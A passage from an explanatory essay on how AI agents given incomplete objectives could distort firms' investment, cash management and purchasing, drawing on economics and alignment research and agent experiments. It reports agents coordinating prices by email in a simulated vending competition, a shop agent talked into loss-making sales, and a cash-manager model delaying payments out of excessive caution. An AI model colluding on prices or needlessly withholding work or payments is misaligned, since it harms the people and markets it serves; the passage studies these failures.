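| Maximise NPV, using a current forecast | 9.6 ÷ 0.10 − 100 = −4 | Stop |
| Maximise NPV, using last year's forecast | 12 ÷ 0.10 − 100 = +20 | Go ahead |
| Maximise growth in capacity | The project adds capacity | Go ahead |
| Use the whole budget | 100 is still unspent | Go ahead |
| Maximise cash plus assets at the end of the year, with assets counted at cost | 100 of plant + 9.6 in cash − 100 spent = +9.6 | Go ahead |

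The agent with last year's forecast maximises the right quantity using old information, whereas the one rewarded for capacity could ignore even a perfect forecast. Whoever tells an agent to spend its whole budget probably wants to keep projects from stalling, and human departments also rush to spend what is left in December. The last agent values a new plant at what it cost, even if the plant earns too little to be worth that, so almost any purchase looks harmless. Charging that agent 10 a year for using the firm's 100 would correct the mistake, because the 9.6 would become a loss of 0.4.

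When the payment was still 12, all five agents would have approved the project. So a firm that tests its agents while sales are healthy can't tell from their decisions which would stop approving projects in a slump.

A lower discount rate can offset the effect of weak demand, and sometimes it should. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession. If the firm's discount rate drops from 10% to 8%, the weakened project is worth 9.6 ÷ 0.08 = 120, and its NPV is back at 20. An agent whose owner fixed the rate at 10% would still reject it. If many firms fixed their agents' discount rates, interest rate cuts would do less to revive investment.

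The agent also has to forecast how long the weakness will last. If the payment stays at 9.6 for three years and then returns to 12, the NPV is about 14, so an agent that approves every project with a positive NPV goes ahead. The payment would have to stay low for about 19 years before the NPV turned negative. With a project this long-lived, an agent following a simple NPV rule would therefore build through any ordinary recession, even with a perfect forecast. But waiting three years and building just before demand recovers is worth about 15 today, slightly more than building now. An agent would delay only if it were told to compare building now with building later.

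Spending limits and stopping conditions can catch problems that the calculation misses. A limit of 100 a year would allow this project, but requiring the agent to ask someone when sales fall more than 10% below forecast would stop it, even if the forecast was a year old. The selling algorithm involved in the 2010 flash crash had no such check and followed trading volume without regard to price.

### Why no objective covers every case

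A careful firm could repair each of these objectives, but only after someone had thought of the problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares giving an AI system an objective with writing a contract for an employee. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists accept that people can rarely write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives have gaps for much the same reasons, and call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

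Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill them in. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because she knows what the law, her reputation and ordinary decency require, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Similarly, a finance director told to expand capacity by a tenth understands that the instruction doesn't apply if the company's biggest customer goes bankrupt.

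This contrast was sharper in 2018 than it is now. Language models have learned a lot about human expectations from text, and a current one might well ask about the bankrupt customer. But it can ask only if it knows about the bankruptcy, and a purchasing agent that sees supplier prices and a budget may never see the sales figures. Training that rewards an agent for hitting a capacity target could also teach it not to ask.

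When a contract can't cover everything, economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm to the agent", so that whoever makes the decisions also bears the results. For an AI agent, this means rewarding it for the firm's long-term profit rather than a narrower measure such as capacity. That would restore the brake in the worked project but would not address the layoff trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, in which each owner correctly calculates that automating is profitable.

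When only some parts of a job are easy to measure, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that it can be better to reward those parts less strongly, or not at all. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gets more repairs, including some that the cars didn't need. Capacity is easy to measure, but demand for it in five years is not, so a strong reward for capacity is risky even when growth is part of what the owner wants.

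*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how an incomplete objective, or proxy, can do harm. In its model, resources are limited and the agent's objective includes only some of the things its owner cares about. The agent can improve these things for a while, but eventually only by taking resources from the things left out.

Suppose an owner has 100 to divide between capacity and a cash reserve, and values each at the square root of the amount. With 20 in capacity and 80 in cash, the total value is about 13.4. An agent told only to raise capacity makes the owner better off at first, so the objective seems to be a good one. The value peaks at about 14.1 when the split is even, but the agent keeps moving cash into capacity until none is left, and the value falls to 10.

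The loss stops at 10 in this example because cash can't fall below zero. If the agent could borrow, the loss would be larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the owner's welfare below any given level, under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the owner, and at least one thing the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. A floor on a firm's cash limits this harm, so a generous lender makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous. But the theorem assumes that the agent pushes its objective as far as it can, and an agent with a small yearly budget might never push it far enough to do harm.

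They also find two remedies. The agent can leave everything outside its objective unchanged, which here would mean not touching the cash reserve. Or the owner can keep updating the objective so that it always includes what matters most at the moment. Updating works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the owner steps in. Buying office supplies meets the second condition, but ordering a factory doesn't, because it commits the firm for years.

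An agent that faithfully pursues the objective it was given can do this damage without diverting money to a goal of its own.

### How closely language models follow instructions

Language models seem to give their instructions priority over making money. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which the traders all ran on GPT-4o and differed mainly in a short description of their role. One prompt read, in full, "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." Others described value investors, who buy stocks that look cheap, or optimists, who believe prices should be higher.

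In the main experiments, eight traders each started with $1 million and 10,000 shares and traded for 15 to 20 rounds. A share paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round and cash earned 5%, so by the formula from the worked project, a share was worth 1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. The traders understood the market and followed their assigned strategies, even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira summed this up on a slide, which said that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so".

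The clearest numbers come from an earlier version with 20 traders, in which the price began at more than three times the share's value. Optimists chose to buy in 91.4% of their decisions, and value investors in 2.1%. One optimist was still buying at about $115 in round 16. It had the official estimate of $28 but multiplied it by ten because its role was to be optimistic. An agent with an accurate forecast can therefore keep buying if its instructions lead it to override the forecast.

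In that run, however, the optimists' wealth grew more than anyone else's, partly because they collected the most dividends, so the run doesn't show that their instructions cost them anything. An agent with a bad instruction can earn good returns for a long time, which makes the instruction harder to notice.

The traders were also better at correcting low prices than high ones. When shares started at $14, half their value, the price rose towards $28. When they started at $56, it stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds. A share price that stayed at twice the shares' value would encourage a real firm to keep expanding. But two of the eight traders were optimists, none was a dedicated value investor, and nobody could bet against the shares, so the result may be due as much to this setup as to the model.

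In a version that Lopez-Lira presented in November 2025, traders could also post messages. Two influencers talked the price up from $28 to $30.80, four traders told to follow the crowd joined in, and the value investors sold to them at the top. Wording also mattered in a Federal Reserve experiment. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that explicit instructions about profit could make AI investors herd.

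Lopez-Lira did not test falling demand, because the average dividend stayed the same throughout. Overpriced shares are the nearest equivalent, since they also give a trader a good reason to stop buying. The traders responded to overpricing when their role made it relevant, but often ignored it otherwise. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be quicker to question a foolish role. But the tendency to follow such a role is unlikely to have disappeared, because developers train models to follow instructions.

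### What happens when agents run a shop

A few agents have run businesses, which involves real purchasing decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with the testing company Andon Labs in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The developer Simon Willison quotes the instructions in a piece also titled *Project Vend*. The agent was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and not to order much more than the shop's machine could hold. It was also told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

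Demand was part of this objective, through both profit and popularity, but the limit on orders depended on shelf space, not sales. The agent still lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things at a large loss, most famously tungsten cubes. It responded to customers but didn't distinguish what they asked for from what they would buy at a price that covered the cost. The Decoder blames excessive friendliness, which presumably came from training, not the shop's instructions. An agent's behaviour thus depends on its developer's training as well as the firm's instructions.

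In the second phase, newer Claude models and better tools made the business profitable, though people could still manipulate it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Agents can therefore make such decisions outside a simulation, but these customers mostly worked for AI companies and may have been more interested in the agent than in the snacks.

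Simulations allow longer and more comparable tests. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent couldn't stock its machine, wrote to executives who didn't exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then protested when it was still charged the daily fee. The agent did try to stop, but because it had failed to restock, not because sales were weak. The simulation also gave it no way to close, and a stopping condition is useful only if the agent can act on it.

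According to The Decoder, every model in that study broke down in some runs, often because the agent misread a delivery schedule. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and includes late deliveries and suppliers who work against the agent.

Agents at risk of losing customers can also respond without investing less. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which three recent models learned that their machines would share a busy street and began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An agent told only to maximise its balance may try to protect its margin by coordinating prices before it buys less stock.

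*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these tests and the most informative about the demand brake. It gave each of five models 20 simulated vending machines, a shared warehouse, 1,372 possible products and 40,000 yuan. The agents had 180 days to maximise their net assets, defined as cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost. The paper compared them with a conventional program that sets stock levels from the last 30 days of demand.

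The program, a simple rule with recent demand built in, finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 over three runs, but the other four models averaged only 92,000 to 148,000. All 15 runs made money, so these agents could run a business. Price explains some of the gap between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which averaged 134,000, cost about an eightieth as much to run as GPT-6.1 Sol.

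Between days 136 and 169 of one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of them hadn't sold at all in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one of the unsold products in the warehouse when it ordered another 80. In another run, DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous visit, and added four items. Shi and colleagues give these as examples and don't estimate how common such mistakes are.

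The objective did little to discourage that last order from Kimi K3. Because the final score valued unsold stock at cost, the 80 units would have lowered it only by the warehouse rent, roughly 20 yuan, even if none ever sold. This is the same weakness as in the last row of the table above. Kimi K3 probably wasn't exploiting it, since it had the lowest average score of the five, and careless repetition is the simpler explanation.

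Given the same objective, some agents bought too much and others too little, so their errors don't all push the economy in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16% of its stock but left machines completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. DeepSeek's model wasted more than ten times as large a share but rarely had an empty machine.

AutoVend's demand varies with the weather, holidays and chance, but the simulation has no lasting slump. Cutting demand by a fifth from day 90 onward would test the brake directly and cost little more than running the benchmark again. The evidence so far covers only how agents handle individual products that don't sell. Most agents managed stock worse than a program that checked recent sales.

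### Putting demand back into the objective

The most obvious remedy is to link the agent's spending limit to sales, but a simple percentage does little. In the accelerator example, a fall in sales from 100 to 95 cut the firm's investment from 20 to 10, whereas a limit of 20% of sales would fall only from 20 to 19. To reproduce the larger cut, the limit would have to follow the accelerator formula, which starts from the capital the firm needs.

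Such a limit works without any judgement from the agent, but for the same reason it would block a good project during a brief dip, or a new product that might replace the sales the firm is losing. If many firms used them, these limits would deepen a slump just as managers' own cuts do.

If forecasts expired after, say, 90 days, the agent that relied on last year's numbers would have to obtain a new forecast or ask a person before spending more. This would mean paying for more forecasts and delaying some good projects. A new forecast isn't always better, either. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models put too much weight on recent trends when they forecast share returns, and were too optimistic overall. If an agent treated sales the same way, it might see one bad quarter as permanent and reject the project with an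 NPV of 14, or see one good quarter as the start of a boom. The firm would also need to cap how much the agent can commit between updates, since otherwise it could spend the whole budget on the first day.

A firm that wants to reward growth could add a penalty for unused capacity. Suppose an agent earns one point for each unit of capacity, and a new project would add 100 units, of which 20 would stand idle after the fall in demand. The penalty would have to exceed five points per idle unit to stop the agent from building. A penalty that high also discourages the spare capacity a firm may need for a busy season or a breakdown, much as Claude Sonnet 5.5's low waste came with empty machines. An agent can also keep capacity in use by selling below cost or making goods that sit in a warehouse, just as mechanics paid per job find extra repairs to do. Rewarding profit directly is usually simpler,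 unless profits take so long to appear that the firm needs an earlier measure.

All three of these protect the firm that owns the agent. In a recession, the public may want firms to keep spending, because each firm's cuts reduce other firms' sales. Someone could add a public aim to the objective, such as keeping suppliers in work. If the agent valued that at 5 in a recession, the project with an NPV of −4 would score +1 and go ahead. The owners would lose 4, and competitors whose agents had no such aim would avoid the loss. Somebody would also have to choose the number and decide when a recession had begun. If the aim were vague enough, the agent could use it to justify almost any purchase, and its owner would find it hard to show afterwards that the decision was wrong.

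A government could get the same result by paying the firm a little over 4 to build during the slump, as many already do with temporary investment tax breaks. An agent that maximises profit would then go ahead without any change to its instructions, and taxpayers would bear the cost instead of the most public-spirited owners. The tax on automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose works similarly, by making each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. But both measures depend on an agent that responds to money. An agent told to use its whole budget would ignore the tax, just as it ignored the fall in demand.

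## Cash management by treasury agents

Requiring a firm to keep a minimum cash balance limits the harm an overspending agent can do, but suppliers may bear some of the cost, because they may have been expecting the cash the firm holds back. In a large company, the treasury department manages this trade-off. Its staff forecast cash coming in and going out over the coming days and months. They move balances between accounts so that one subsidiary doesn't borrow while another has unused cash, and they decide when to pay suppliers. They also hedge currencies by fixing exchange rates in advance. A European firm that expects $10 million in three months can agree today on the rate at which it will exchange those dollars for euros. If cash runs low, the treasury draws on a credit line, which is a bank's standing promise to lend up to a limit.

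A treasury agent's decisions determine whether a company has the money to build a factory, though not whether the factory is worth building. The agent can therefore change when a lack of cash starts to limit investment.

### What the agents may do alone

In September 2026 the payments company Ripple added AI agents to its treasury software. *Ripple Just Put AI Agents Inside Its Treasury Software* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the agents monitor cash across accounts, flag risks and draft recommendations, citing the company policy behind each one. A person must approve every action before the software carries it out. Ripple says that 60% of eligible customers already used its earlier tool for spotting risks, and 44% used its forecasting tool.

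Bank of America offers a narrower tool. Its CashPro platform, which processed 213 million payments in the first half of 2026, forecasts clients' cash. It now also analyses how efficiently clients make payments and compares them with similar companies, according to *Bank of America wants AI to do treasury's grunt work* (Estrada, 2026). Staff still decide what to do with the results, but the comparison could make firms more alike, because a treasurer who learns that competitors pay a week later has a reason to delay payments too.

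OpenAI and the accountancy firm PwC go further by having agents execute and coordinate finance work while PwC employees supervise (Crosdale, 2026, *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents*). The first customer is OpenAI's own finance department, which uses agents to monitor payments, review contracts and update forecasts. Supervision is looser than approving each action, but the tasks OpenAI lists for its agents don't include choosing when to pay a supplier.

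Agents that hedge currencies or draw on credit lines by themselves are harder to find. BankingHub's *At the edge of autonomy* suggests that banks might sell a service in which agents anticipate a client's funding needs and arrange the money. Estrada cites a Deloitte report that agentic AI in treasury is moving "beyond pilots" to run entire workflows. That may be true of forecasting and analysis, but with the products from Ripple and Bank of America, a person still makes the decision to move money.

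### How one firm's caution reaches the next

Suppose a firm lets its agent decide when to pay invoices. Sales weaken, so the agent forecasts less cash coming in. It raises the firm's cash buffer, the minimum balance it keeps, and pays some invoices late. The firm's suppliers receive less than their own agents expected, so those agents lower their forecasts, raise their buffers and delay payments too.

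A payment delay can grow as it passes from firm to firm. If a firm with no spare cash receives 10 less than expected, it must pay out 10 less. If its agent also takes the shortfall as a bad sign and adds a fifth of it, 2, to the cash buffer, the firm pays out 12 less. A supplier that follows the same rule pays out 14.4 less, and the next one 17.3 less. A firm with enough spare cash would absorb the shortfall and still pay its suppliers in full.

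When firms owe each other money in a ring, cautious treasury agents can stop all payments. Suppose three firms each hold 120 and owe 100 to the next, with the last owing the first, so the debts cancel out. If each agent must keep at least 20, all three can pay at once, and the incoming 100 restores each balance to 120. But if a bad forecast leads all three agents to raise the minimum to 40, paying first would leave a firm with only 20, so no agent pays until its own customer does, and all the debts stay unpaid.

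| Agents' rule | What each firm pays | Debts left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 20, pay only whole invoices | 100 | 0 |
| Keep 40, pay only whole invoices | 0 | 300 |
| Keep 40, allow part-payments | 80, then 20 | 0 |
| Keep 40, pay only whole invoices, but one firm borrows 20 for a day | 100, one firm after another | 0 |

Such a freeze is called gridlock. In this ring, a loan of 20 allows 300 of payments, because the borrower can pay its supplier, which can pay the next firm, which can pay the borrower. Anyone who could see all three debts could also cancel them against each other without using any cash. But each agent sees only its own balance and invoices, so waiting looks sensible.

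Part-payments rescue these firms because the buffer stays at 40. El Kaissi (2026), in *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks*, shows mathematically that a freeze can happen even with part-payments if the buffer grows as receipts go missing. His model concerns banks that hold back cash they could pay out because they may need it later in the day. A bank keeps adding to its reserve until

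chance of running short × cost of running short = cost of paying late

If running short costs the bank 2% of the missing sum and paying late costs 1%, the bank holds back cash until the chance of running short falls to one half. If paying late cost 2% or more, the bank would never hold back money it owed.

The same idea applies to the ring. Suppose each firm wants a buffer of 40, plus 0.8 for every 1 it fails to receive. A firm that expects its 100 to arrive counts on having 220, so it keeps 40 and pays in full. A firm that expects nothing wants a buffer of 120, which is all it has, so it pays nothing. Either expectation comes true if all three firms share it. But a response of 0.8 is strong. With the figure of about 0.29 that El Kaissi uses in one example, the ring could freeze only if each firm held less than about 69.

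While everyone pays on time, no receipts go missing, so nobody sees how strongly the buffers would respond if some did. El Kaissi concludes that a record of full payment can't show whether a network is at risk of freezing. Even after a freeze, the records may not reveal it. In his example with four banks, £255 million falls due one morning, and the banks have enough cash to pay all of it. A partial freeze delays £233 million, but every debt is eventually settled, so the freeze would not appear in a list of defaults.

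El Kaissi also proves that payments have only one possible outcome when the debts contain no loops. Delays can still grow along a supply chain that runs in one direction, but expectations alone can't stop payments. This makes gridlock more plausible among banks, which constantly owe one another money, than between a supermarket and the farms that supply it. People can cause gridlock as easily as software can. El Kaissi cites evidence that banks held precautionary reserves during the financial turmoil of 2007–08.

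### A language model as a bank's cash manager

The closest experiments with AI also involve banks. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a cash manager in a system that settles each payment individually, as Fedwire does in the United States. A bank in such a system can get cash from the central bank by pledging assets, which is costly, or wait for other banks' payments and reuse that money. If too many banks wait, payments can stall. Rule-based software already handles some small, non-urgent payments.

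In the simplest scenario, the bank had $10 and two $1 payments to make, and an urgent $10 payment might arise in the next period. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs. It did so whether the prompt called the large payment "urgent" or "important", and did the same when Aldasoro and Desai scaled the amounts up to billions.

Aldasoro and Desai also lowered the chance of the urgent payment. At 1%, the model still delayed in every run, and at 0.1% it delayed in seven out of ten. They present this as a consistent precautionary motive, but it can also be read as excessive caution. At 0.1%, paying the two small sums would have left the bank $2 short in one case out of a thousand. If the bank could borrow that $2, waiting would be worthwhile only if the loan cost at least 1,000 times as much as the delay. The prompt gave no costs, so delaying wasn't strictly wrong.

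The next scenario added a likely incoming payment. The bank again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting to go out. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment later. In nine of ten runs the model sent the $1 and held the $2, and in the other run it sent nothing. Aldasoro and Desai call sending only the $1 not fully optimal, because it neither protects the whole $10 nor makes full use of the money that will probably arrive.

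In the most complicated scenario, the model had to decide how much cash to obtain at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. It had to pay $5 for certain, and then had a 90% chance of having to make an urgent payment of $10. It also had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the two periods. It chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two. Choosing $5 was a good decision, because an extra $5 would have cost 7.5 cents and, with emergency borrowing at 3%, saved about half a cent on average. But the model underestimated the risk of having to borrow. It put the risk at 0.045% because it considered only the case in which neither $5 arrives. The bank would be short of the urgent $10 if either one failed to arrive, and the chance of that shortfall is about 1.8%.

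Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online form containing such decisions by itself. It completed the form and tended to ask for human help with suspicious cases, such as several $50 million transfers from a client that usually sent $1 million to $5 million.

The results show that a general-purpose model can make reasonable cash decisions without special training, but not what happens when other banks respond, because the chance of incoming money was a fixed number in the prompt. In the ring, that chance depends on what the other agents decide. Aldasoro and Desai note that their agent considered only its own costs and risks, and in a later summary they call for simulations with many agents before any system-wide use. A later study by Danisman, Desai and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems*, examines how such agents affect one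 another.

### The Bundesbank's warning

PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) brought finance departments the fear that many treasury agents could hold back cash at the same time. According to the article, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warned that treasury agents trained on similar models and pursuing similar goals could create "herd behavior". They might all delay payments at once and cause gridlock, or all move cash, hedge currencies or cut their exposure to the same trading partner. The 10,000 in the headline is illustrative.

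The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in its September monthly report, covers payments that AI agents plan and start. It lists herding by similar agents as a possible risk that could strengthen threats to the financial system. It also reports that agentic payments have only a small share of the market and are mostly at an early stage of development, and that the technology is starting to concentrate on a few protocols, interfaces and platforms. This concentration makes the warning about herding more plausible, but firms that share a platform can still give their agents different instructions. Herding remains a conjecture, and most of these agents don't yet have the authority to cause it.

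An IMF note also lists correlated agent behaviour among the risks of agentic payments, and Payment Expert (2026) reports that the note describes adoption as still experimental. In November Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that agents could speed up runs on bank deposits, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*. These warnings all assume that similar systems will react alike, so their agreement adds little evidence that they will.

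Aldasoro and Desai's repeated runs come closer to a test, although they were meant to check reliability. Each run started in a fresh session, so ten runs resemble ten banks that use the same model and face the same situation. In the simplest scenario, all ten banks would have delayed their payments. Consistent cash management helps a single bank, but it makes a simultaneous freeze more likely if every bank uses the same model.

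Real firms would differ from one another more than those ten runs did. They have different balances and suppliers, and Ripple's agents follow policies that each client sets, so the same model might keep a buffer of 20 at one firm and 40 at another. In the ring, a single firm that kept its minimum at 20 would get everyone paid. But a recession worsens most firms' forecasts in the same month, and agents that update those forecasts daily would shorten the time between one firm's delay and the next. Requiring human approval would slow this down, unless the approvers all accepted the same recommendation.

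### Too much caution

Late payment can reduce investment even when customers buy as much as before. The firm in the first section had sales of 100 and exactly 20 left over to replace its equipment. If its customers' agents hold back 5 until the following year, it has only 15 to spend, just as if its sales had fallen by 5%. The next year the late 5 arrives, so the firm receives 100 even if the customers hold back another 5. It would fall short again if they held back more than that. But a firm that can't borrow may already have cancelled its equipment orders.

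Treasury agents that value safety would probably hold back too much cash, the opposite of the runaway investment in Citrini's scenario. If they respond to the same bad news, they would all do so at once. Firms could reduce this risk by allowing part-payments and by letting the buffer fall in an emergency instead of raising it. A buffer that an agent may never use does little for the firm that holds it, and in the ring such buffers stopped everyone from paying.

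Excessive caution in the treasury might not offset excessive investment elsewhere. A technology company with a large cash pile and willing lenders can keep building data centres while its customers pay late. A small supplier with one bank and three weeks of cash would have to cut back first, even if its planned investment was more sensible.

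## Automated purchasing and inventory

A small supplier can lose orders as well as wait for late payments, and many large firms use software to calculate those orders. This software usually starts from recent sales, so it orders less when sales fall. Its typical fault is to cut orders by more than customers have cut their purchases.

### From sales to orders

A typical system forecasts weekly sales, for example by averaging recent weeks. It multiplies the forecast by the number of weeks a delivery takes (the lead time) to get a target stock, and may add some extra for safety. It then orders enough to bring the stock, including goods already on the way, up to the target.

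Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week, deliveries take two weeks, and the forecast is the average of the last four weeks. The target stock is 200, or two weeks of forecast sales. One week the shop sells only 80, which lowers the forecast to 95 and the target to 190. The shop has 120 left, so it orders 70. Sales fell by 20 but the order fell by 30, because the shop is both replacing fewer units and reducing its stock. If sales stay at 80, it orders 70 a week for four weeks, while the average falls to 80, and then orders 80.

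Its supplier sees orders of 70 and may mistake them for true demand. If the supplier follows the same rule, it first cuts its own order to 55, and the next firm up the chain cuts its order to about 33, a 67% fall in response to a 20% fall in sales.

Executives at Procter & Gamble named this growth in swings the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Parents bought the company's nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated more, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated more still.

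Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, worked out how large the effect must be. With a lead time of L weeks and a forecast that averages p weeks, the shop's rule comes to

order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that drops out of the average

In the example, that is 1.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = 70. If sales vary independently from week to week, the variance of the orders (the average squared distance from their mean) is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of sales. In general,

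variance of orders ÷ variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The ratio can be higher than this because safety stock also changes with the forecast. Averaging over ten weeks instead of four lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.48. Keeping the four-week average but cutting the lead time to one week lowers it to 1.625. Automation could both speed up delivery, which damps the swings, and make forecasts react faster, which amplifies them.

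The formula assumes that the shop can return surplus stock for free, though simulations suggest that this makes little difference. It also assumes that each week's sales are independent of the last, which matters more because in a slump one bad week usually follows another. With a correlation of 0.9 between one week's sales and the next, the ratio drops from 2.5 to about 1.5.

A shop that never changed its target would cause no bullwhip effect, since it would order only what it had sold. But if sales settled at 80, it would keep holding 200 units when it needed only 160. A firm therefore has to choose between carrying surplus stock and passing a larger shock to its suppliers. Firms also make the swings in orders worse by ordering in bulk, stocking up during promotions, and asking for more than they need when they expect a shortage.

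### Language models in the beer game

The standard experiment on this problem is the beer distribution game, which dates from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how many cases of beer to order or brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. People reliably produce a bullwhip effect, partly because they overlook beer they have already ordered and order it again. Language models make the same mistake, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

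Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each role and compared the results with those of Georgia Tech student teams. Each case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer cost $1. The average student team's costs over 20 weeks were $3,207. In some runs, a budget limited each agent's spending on orders.

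| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Average cost with a budget limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 |

The student average is a poor summary of how people played. Of the 11 teams it covers, five spent less than $1,100, four spent more than $4,700, and the median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini without a budget therefore beat the student average but not the median team. Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, did better than all but one team. Long and colleagues also excluded a twelfth team that spent $208,920, so people could make far worse mistakes than the average suggests.

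The models' results also varied a lot between identical runs. Over 25 weeks, costs with GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run. To find out how much of this variation came from the models, Long and colleagues had customers buy four cases every week in every run. Orders still diverged between runs, more at the factory than at the retailer, and more as the weeks went by. They call this "agent bullwhip". Having the model answer each question 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help.

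Agent bullwhip matters for the demand brake because a factory's orders might collapse even though customers are buying as much as before. Its managers, or its own agent, could then mistake the drop in orders for a drop in demand and cancel an investment.

The budget limit, an example of the brake by constraint, was the simplest remedy. In the 25-week game, it cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. But it capped each agent's spending at twice the total customer demand over the game, which no real firm knows in advance.

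Training worked better still when all four roles shared one model. Long and colleagues trained a single model on the experience of every role, and the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent firms would find separate models much easier to train, because a shared model requires them to pool data about their costs.

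Sharing information during the game also had mixed effects. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7 to 38%, depending on the model. Telling them about stock levels helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect. Sharing stock levels seems to help people more. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which it reduced the swings in human players' orders but did not eliminate them.

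Newer models do not clearly avoid this problem. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna run a similar four-company chain for 12 periods, with customers buying about 12 units per period. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a textbook stock rule. For the company farthest from customers, the models' ratio ranged from 13 to 179.

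Most of this came from ordering in bulk. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Deliveries had no fixed cost that would justify bulk orders. The swings affected suppliers but hardly affected customers, since the retailers filled at least 94% of demand in every game.

Amar's results are better evidence that the models amplify demand than of how much they amplify it. In one pair of games with identical customers, the factory's ratio was 6.9 and then 113.4. All three models are small, Amar tested each game with only three patterns of demand, and she has no human results yet.

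Neither experiment included a slump. Customers in the standard beer game double their purchases from four cases to eight and never cut back, while demand in Amar's experiment varies around a constant average. Researchers could easily run the beer game in reverse, from eight cases to four, and see how far the factory's orders overshoot the drop.

### Retailers that automated their buyers' work

Large retailers automated parts of purchasing well before language models could run a simulated supply chain. At Amazon, employees called vendor managers used to forecast sales, place orders and negotiate with suppliers. During the 2010s the company moved much of this work to software, under a programme called Hands off the Wheel that Bloomberg described in 2018. Staff could still intervene, but the programme aimed to reduce how often they did. Bloomberg's account doesn't show whether Amazon's orders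 became steadier as a result.

Walmart delegated bargaining instead. In a Canadian pilot that Remko Van Hoek and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, a chatbot from Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them. The agreements saved Walmart 1.5% on average and gave it more time to pay. The chatbot bargained over terms within limits Walmart had set, so it had little influence on how much Walmart bought. It affects the demand brake indirectly, by delaying payments to suppliers.

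How much people add probably depends on when they can intervene. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested several arrangements in an inventory game, where higher scores are better. A conventional stock algorithm alone scored 0.376, and a language model that adjusted the algorithm's suggestions scored 0.482. When a person made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation and reasoning, the score rose to 0.534. But when the model made the decisions and a person only gave it strategic advice every few periods, the score was 0.464, no better than without the person. Players in a game can study every order, which a buyer responsible for thousands of products can't do.

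### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow used algorithms to make much larger purchases. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business bought homes from their owners, then renovated and resold them. Zillow closed it in November 2021 after it had bought thousands of homes for more than it could sell them for.

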